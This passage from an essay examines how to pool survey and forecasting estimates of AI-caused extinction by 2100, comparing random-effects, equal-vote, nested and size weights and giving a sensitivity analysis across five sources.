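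An analyst has to estimate *t*² from the sources themselves. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) warn in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* that the estimate is highly imprecise with two to four studies. Even with six large sources and an estimate of 3.5, a 95% interval for *t*² would run from about 1.4 to 21. This imprecision hardly affects the weights, because the thousand people would get between 1.02 and 1.35 times the weight of the 13 across that whole interval.

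It matters much more for the uncertainty of the result. Higgins and colleagues invented a set of 80 studies with wildly scattered results that gave exactly the same average and standard error as eight real trials that agreed with one another. Anyone who reported only the average would have described the two sets identically. They recommend adding a prediction interval, which estimates where the underlying average of a new, similar study would fall. For *k* sources with a pooled value *m* and a standard error SE, their approximate 95% interval is

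$$m \pm c_{k-2}\sqrt{t^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where *c* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. If six large sources pool to 3% and *t*² is 3.5, the interval runs from about 0.01% to 89%. In other words, the six would tell us almost nothing about what a seventh group would say.

### A sample of what?

Random-effects weights are harder to justify here because the sources plainly aren't a fair sample of all possible sources. Higgins and colleagues call it a common misinterpretation to think of studies as randomly sampled, because researchers design each one in response to earlier results. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, recruited its 11 sceptics from the XPT because of their answers there.

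Their alternative is a weaker assumption called exchangeability, under which an analyst may expect the sources to differ but cannot tell in advance which will be higher. This assumption also fails for AI extinction. Anyone who knew the earlier results would expect a new survey of people at a summit on existential security to give a higher figure than a new survey of superforecasters. Higgins and colleagues suggest allowing for known differences first and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. With six sources and three kinds of respondent, though, this would leave very little data from which to estimate anything.

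Giving each source an equal vote keeps large groups from swamping small ones, but it also makes the pooled estimate depend heavily on which groups have been surveyed. Nobody seems to have surveyed prominent sceptics as a group, for example, and one guess is that a typical sceptic would say one in a million. Suppose six sources pool to 3% by the geometric mean of odds with equal votes. Adding a survey of 50 sceptics at one in a million would lower the result to 0.7%. If the six sources had 2,642 respondents in total and pooled to 3% with size weights, the same survey would lower the result only to 2.5%.

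Another difference from medicine is that a drug may work better in one hospital's patients than in another's, so its average effect across hospitals is meaningful even if every trial is perfect. The AI sources are all judging the same event, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Once their questions match, the differences between their estimates reflect what they know and the errors they make. Averaging removes those errors only if they cancel out. Higgins and colleagues quote the statistician David Cox, who said that treating systematic errors as independent and zero on average "deserves extreme caution".

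A more modest approach is the fixed-effects model (plural "effects"), which *Statistical Models for Meta-Analysis* distinguishes from the random-effects model. It treats the included studies as the only ones of interest. An analyst using it would present the pooled estimate as a summary of what those particular groups said. That is easier to defend, but it doesn't estimate what other groups would say.

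### How many votes the XPT gets

Giving each source one vote requires deciding what counts as a source, and that decision can change the result even when nobody's answer changes. In the example with eight people, the equal-vote mean of the medians is 16.5%. It would be 7.5% if the five people in source A had published separate estimates, or 23.25% if the three people in source B had done so instead. The size-weighted mean of means is 13.1% however the eight people are grouped, which is probably the best argument for weighting by size.

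Random-effects weights have the same defect as equal votes. With the variances used above, splitting a survey of 1,000 people into two surveys of 500 almost exactly doubles its total weight.

The XPT could count as one source or two. Its superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in the same months for the same organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, which merged their teams for part of the tournament. However, the institute publishes their medians separately and describes them as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The debates barely changed either group's forecasts, so it seems fairer to me to give the superforecasters and the AI experts one vote each than to have them share one. But the same reasoning would give another vote to the XPT's 15 general experts on existential risk, and perhaps one to its nuclear experts, who also forecast AI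 extinction.

Giving each survey one vote also favors groups that are surveyed repeatedly. Safety specialists answered two surveys in 2021 and another at the 2026 Summit, so this small community would get three votes. A group could increase its influence on the pooled estimate by surveying itself more often.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard of AI models' forecasts that runs weekly, with each model doing its own research. One vote per run would give the dashboard 52 votes a year, more than all the human sources combined. Weighting by size doesn't solve this, because it's unclear whether four models forecasting weekly count as one respondent, four, or 208 a year.

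Nested votes deal with most of this. The analyst first divides the total weight equally between broad groups, then divides each group's share between its sources. A new survey of safety specialists takes weight from the earlier ones and leaves everyone else's alone. The groups can be populations (forecasters, AI researchers, safety specialists) or organisers. Here are the weights that six sources would get under five schemes, leaving aside the differences between their questions:

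| Source | Respondents | Size | Random effects | Equal vote | Nested by population | Nested by organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 88 | 3.3% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts | 29 | 1.1% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 100-year question | 655 | 24.8% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 2026 Summit | 59 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 20% |
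| Samotsvety, takeover | 11 | 0.4% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Metaculus, extinction | about 1,800 | 68.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 20% |

The random-effects column again uses variances of 6.25 and 3.5, and nearly matches an equal vote. The other columns differ a lot. Nesting by population gives the Summit 15 times the weight it gets when sources are weighted by size, because it is the only survey of safety specialists on the list.

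Nesting by organiser makes sense if the main worry is that one team's wording or recruitment affects all its results. It makes less sense for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose sources disagree more with one another than with most outsiders. Nesting by population seems more suitable, since the kind of person asked predicts the answer better than anything else. But it depends on sorting people correctly. Many XPT experts had been to effective altruism meetups, so one could reasonably group the tournament's AI experts with the safety specialists. AI Impacts would then be the only survey of AI researchers, and its weight would double to 33.3%.

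Choosing which populations to include is a judgement about whose estimates should count. The general public would make a good fourth group, and leaving it out is equivalent to giving it a quality weight of zero.

### Weighting by quality

Some people would rather weight the sources by quality. A reader of Hadshar's write-up asked how much to trust Samotsvety, which put the chance of AI takeover at 25%, when the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at only 2.13%. One respondent favoured the XPT because it had more forecasters and rewarded them for predicting one another's answers, and because those who were best at that gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. The respondent also guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the question for longer and knew more about the technology, which would be reasons to favour Samotsvety.

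None of these reasons is decisive. The difference in size matters little when sources disagree this much, and the XPT's rewards applied only indirectly to its headline figures. Samotsvety spent weeks discussing Joe Carlsmith's report, but the XPT lasted four months. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the XPT's forecasts the "gold standard", but in the context of biological catastrophes, and it adds that the forecasts needn't be correct.

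Readers also disagreed about what kind of expertise the question requires. One argued that technical knowledge matters more for AI than for geopolitics, which most people understand passably from the news and where past events suggest how often something happens. Another replied that extinction by AI would involve some struggle between AI and humanity, and that people who write software aren't experts on conflict or future weapons. Both points seem right, but the first supports giving technical experts more weight and the second supports giving them less.

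A track record would be better evidence than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. There is some justification for leaving out educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, far worse than the superforecasters and experts.

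On AI, the experts did better. The probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened were:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

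If these were four independent tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But AI that improves faster than expected will probably do so on all four at once, and if they count as a single test, the odds are nearer 3 to 1. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and in AI those expectations turned out to be right.

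Accuracy on these questions is little help in deciding whom to believe on extinction. Among the experts in the follow-up, near-term accuracy had no meaningful relationship with estimates of long-term risk. The participants most worried about AI and those most sceptical had made very similar short-run forecasts. In the public sample, however, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower risks.

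A lack of correlation among the experts doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and in a group of 29 AI experts a correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could easily be missed. But we can't derive weights from a relationship that hasn't been detected.

Later results on AI progress agree with those from the benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Quality weights based on these results would give company heads the most influence over the pool, but their companies' interests are a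 good reason not to weight them that way.

When a source has a known error, correcting the error is often better than giving the source less weight. The XPT's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which now looks far too low. Someone who expects AGI well before then can still use the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction given AGI by 2070, after allowing for the other causes of extinction it includes. The AI experts' estimate under the same condition was 6%, so the superforecasters' low forecast for AGI explains only part of the disagreement between the two groups.

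Better track records may eventually help set the weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, to learn which kinds of forecaster predict AI best and weight their longer-range forecasts accordingly. It describes extending such methods to distant questions as still an open problem. On short-run questions, choosing forecasters by track record can work better than including more of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a Metaculus tournament, a team of the top ten AI forecasting programs scored −0.26 points per question against professional human forecasters, where zero would be a tie. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08.

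Without a useful track record, quality weights are a matter of opinion. People can favour the estimates they already believe, giving most credit for forecasting records if they believe the low ones or for technical knowledge if they believe the high ones. Higgins and colleagues advise against combining a study's merits into a single score, and prefer to examine specific features one at a time. For extinction estimates, those might be the hours participants spent, how the organisers chose them and whether they had to give reasons. But half a dozen sources are too few to separate the effect of each feature.

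The latest *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an analysis under different choices when a judgement might affect the result (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*). Quality weights often change the result less than one might expect from the arguments over them. Suppose one of six equally weighted sources gives odds ten times those of the other five. Doubling its weight raises its share of the total from 16.7% to 28.6% and the pooled odds by about a third, while dropping it lowers them by about a third.

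## The combined figure under different rules

Nobody appears to have published a sensitivity analysis of this kind for AI extinction, so the calculations below are an original illustration and not any organisation's estimate. They start from five sources. The last two columns show each figure converted into a chance of AI extinction by 2100, assuming either 25% or 78% of AI takeovers end in extinction.

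| Source | Answers | Headline figure | Mean, if published | Converted, 25% | Converted, 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | – | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 29 | 3% | – | 3% | 3% |
| AI Impacts 2023, 100-year question | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 0.97% | 3.0% |
| Samotsvety, takeover | 11 | 25% | – | 6.25% | 19.5% |
| 2026 Summit | 59 | 25% | 34% | 6.25% | 19.5% |

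Four of the headline figures are medians, while Samotsvety's is a trimmed geometric mean of odds.

If the five sources are weighted equally and their figures are left unconverted, the arithmetic mean is 11.7%. The two figures of 25% account for 86% of it. The median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 5.5%, based on log odds of −5.57, −3.48, −2.94, −1.10 and −1.10, which average −2.84. The five sources asked about different events, so none of these results is the probability of any particular event.

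Here is how the three results change under other choices. Every row uses equal votes and the headline figures unless it says otherwise.

| Calculation | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five sources** | 11.7% | 5% | 5.5% |
| **Different sources** | | | |
| Without Samotsvety and the Summit | 2.8% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Without just one of those two | 8.3% | 4% | 3.7% |
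| Without the superforecasters | 14.5% | 15% | 10.4% |
| Without the XPT's AI experts | 13.8% | 15% | 6.4% |
| Without AI Impacts | 13.3% | 14% | 5.7% |
| XPT groups only | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Adding Metaculus at 0.3% | 9.8% | 4% | 3.4% |
| Adding Metaculus at 1% | 9.9% | 4% | 4.2% |
| Adding a Harvard audience at 50% | 18.1% | 15% | 8.6% |
| **Means within sources** | | | |
| Means where published | 15.4% | 14.4% | 7.5% |
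| **Different weights** | | | |
| Size weights | 6.1% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Size weights, means where published | 14.1% | 14.4% | 10.4% |
| Size weights, adding Metaculus at 1% | 2.6% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Nested by population | 13.9% | 15% | 7.3% |
| **Converted to AI extinction by 2100** | | | |
| 25% of takeovers end in extinction | 3.4% | 3% | 2.2% |
| The same, size weights | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, nested by population | 3.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
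| 78% of takeovers end in extinction | 9.1% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| The same, size weights | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| The same, nested by population | 10.8% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

### Which sources to admit

Leaving out Samotsvety and the Summit cuts the arithmetic mean by a factor of four and the geometric mean of odds by a factor of three. Leaving them out is defensible because neither asked about extinction alone. But AI Impacts' question also covered permanent disempowerment, so applying the same standard to every source would leave only the two XPT groups. The arithmetic mean of their figures is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.1%.

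Dropping the superforecasters instead raises the geometric mean of odds to 10.4%. Superforecasters have underestimated progress in AI, which might be a reason to drop them. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that they and the experts were about equally accurate overall on the XPT's resolved questions, which makes it hard to justify dropping only one group.

Of the five sources, Samotsvety and the Summit affect the arithmetic mean most, and removing either lowers it from 11.7% to 8.3%. The superforecasters affect the geometric mean of odds most, because their 0.38% is much further from the other figures in ratio than in percentage points. AI Impacts has by far the most respondents, but leaving it out hardly changes the geometric mean of odds, because its 5% is close to the combined figure.

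For the same reason, a newer AI Impacts survey might not change the combined figure much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 wave whose results are still to come. If its median were 10%, twice the 2023 figure, the geometric mean of odds would rise only from 5.5% to 6.4%. The 2023 median also looks fairly robust, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

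Adding a public platform lowers all three results. The 0.3% in the table is the Metaculus figure quoted in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*. It covers extinction from any cause, so the same forecasters' figure for AI alone should be lower. Using the newer 1% from jzima's question instead raises the geometric mean of odds from 3.4% to 4.2%, but raises the arithmetic mean by only 0.1 percentage points.

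Including a self-selected audience can instead raise the combined figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their mean was 50.5% and their median fell in the 40–60% band. Adding them at 50% takes the arithmetic mean to 18.1% and the geometric mean of odds to 8.6%. The paper suggests self-selection as one reason why the audience's answers were so much higher than AI researchers'. People also chose whether to enter the XPT, and the Summit's organisers chose whom to invite, so those samples differ from the audience only in degree. Nobody has stated a rule for how much selection should exclude a survey.

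The median can jump with so few sources, even though it may look like the safest of the three rules. No source gave a figure between 5% and 25%, so removing the superforecasters or adding the Harvard audience moves the median from 5% to 15%.

### Converting the events

The two XPT figures need no conversion. For Samotsvety's 25%, the calculation multiplies the chance of takeover by each share. It leaves out extinction without takeover and the condition that no earlier catastrophe strikes.

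If the hazard rate is constant, AI Impacts' 5% becomes 3.9% by 2100. Multiplying that by the same shares gives 0.97% or 3.0%, if "extinction or similar disempowerment" is roughly the same event as a takeover. The Summit's figure already runs to 2100, but it covers every cause, and the table treats all of it as risk from AI.

That last assumption is too generous, but correcting it changes the combined figure only slightly. In the latest LEAP results, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that if AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of mass death this century to AI. Applying that share to the Summit lowers the converted geometric means of odds from 2.2% and 4.4% to 2.0% and 4.0%. People who attend a summit on existential security probably attribute more than two-thirds of the risk to AI, so the true correction may be smaller.

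The share of takeovers assumed to end in extinction matters much more. A share of 25% gives an arithmetic mean of 3.4%, and a share of 78% gives 9.1%. Both shares are individuals' guesses. Choosing between them changes the combined figure more than switching from equal votes to size weights does in the unconverted calculation, even though size weights give 655 AI researchers most of the influence.

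Conversion also shrinks the disagreement: the highest headline figure is 66 times the lowest before conversion and 16 times the lowest with the 25% share. Some of the apparent dispute between superforecasters and safety specialists could therefore be about what happens after a takeover, or could arise because they answered different questions. The 25% share also reduces the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds from 2.1 to about 1.6.

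Dropping the sources with mismatched events can give similar answers to converting them. Without Samotsvety and the Summit, the two means are 2.8% and 1.8%, and with all five sources converted at a 25% share, they are 3.4% and 2.2%. This agreement depends on the low share, because converting at 78% leaves the two sources at 19.5% each, and they still dominate the arithmetic mean.

LEAP, the newest human source, is not in the table because converting its figures to a chance of extinction, roughly 0.7% to 2%, relied on too many borrowed assumptions. Including that range would lower the converted geometric mean of odds from 2.2% to 1.8–2.1%, or from 4.4% to 3.3–3.9%.

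### Weights and means

The five sources have 842 answers in total, 655 of them from the AI Impacts survey. Weighting each source by its number of answers gives that survey 78% of the weight and pulls both means towards 5%. The arithmetic mean falls from 11.7% to 6.1%, and the geometric mean of odds falls from 5.5% to 4.4%.

The survey could be weighted by all 2,637 answers to its three extinction questions instead of 655. The AI Impacts page points out that the survey assigned these questions at random, so each group of respondents is a random sample of all participants, and that almost all participants answered one of them. Entering every answer at 5% would give the survey 93% of the weight and leave 7% for the other four sources. The two means would then be 5.3% and 4.8%. However, this would hide a difference that the survey was designed to detect, because the 661 people asked about losing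 control of AI had a median of 10%.

Size weights have a larger effect after conversion, because AI Impacts' figure is then one of the lowest. With the 25% share, they cut the arithmetic mean from 3.4% to 1.4%. With size weights, adding Metaculus, which has roughly 1,800 forecasters, cuts the arithmetic mean of the unconverted figures from 6.1% to 2.6%. With equal votes, adding Metaculus lowers it only from 11.7% to 9.9%.

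Nesting by population raises the arithmetic mean to 13.9% because the Summit gets a third of the weight. If the XPT's 29 AI experts count as safety specialists, AI Impacts gets that third instead and the mean falls to 10.6%, slightly below its value without nesting. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 7.3% to 5.4%, back to its value without nesting.

Means can replace medians only for the Summit and the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues. This raises the arithmetic mean from 11.7% to 15.4% with equal weights, and from 6.1% to 14.1% with weights based on size. The second increase is larger because AI Impacts has most of the weight and its figure nearly triples.

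This comparison is uneven because it uses the higher means for AI Impacts and the Summit but keeps the medians for the XPT groups. Anyone could calculate the XPT means from the tournament's public data. They might well be far above the medians too, as the mean is on Metaculus' question about extinction within five years of AGI.

### Which choices matter most

The next table compares the highest and lowest results when only one choice differs from those used in the first row of the results.

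| Choice | Highest ÷ lowest, arithmetic mean | Highest ÷ lowest, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources to admit | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Whether and how to convert the events | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Pooling rule | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Weights | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Median or mean within a source | 1.3 | 1.3 |

(The pooling rule has the same ratio in both columns because changing it means moving between them, or to the median.)

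The choice of sources has the largest effect even under a milder test. Dropping only Samotsvety and the Summit changes the two means by factors of 4.2 and 3.1, more than conversion does. But the choices of sources and conversion overlap, since the sources with the highest figures are also among those whose events need converting.

The order of the bottom three choices is less certain. With size weights, both pools more than double when published means are used, so that choice would move from the bottom of the table to about the level of the pooling rule. With median pooling, switching to published means or nesting by population nearly triples the result, while conversion changes it by less than a factor of two.

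### Why the range is not a confidence interval

Each row is a different calculation on largely the same few numbers, and the results run from about 1% to 18%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The numbers used here are not a random sample, and some of them estimate different events, so the range of results is not a margin of error.

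An analyst could widen or narrow the range by adding or removing calculations, without learning anything new about AI. For the people who best predicted others' forecasts, Hadshar gives medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. The geometric mean of odds for those two figures is 0.15%. Dropping the superforecasters and using means where published gives an arithmetic mean of 19.1%. Both calculations use only sources from the original five.

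Each row is also calculated as if every input were exact. For the XPT medians, Grace and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. Moving the AI experts' figure from the bottom of its interval to the top, with everything else fixed, raises the geometric mean of odds from 3.9% to 7.0%. This change is slightly larger than the effect of changing the weights, and it reflects only chance variation in which 29 people answered.

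A conventional interval would be wider than the whole table. Suppose the five sources were an independent random sample of possible sources. Their log odds have a standard deviation of 1.87, so the 95% interval for the average is

$$-2.84 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{1.87}{\sqrt{5}}$$

or about 0.6% to 37% as a probability. The sources are neither independent nor a random sample, and if they share errors, even this interval is too narrow.
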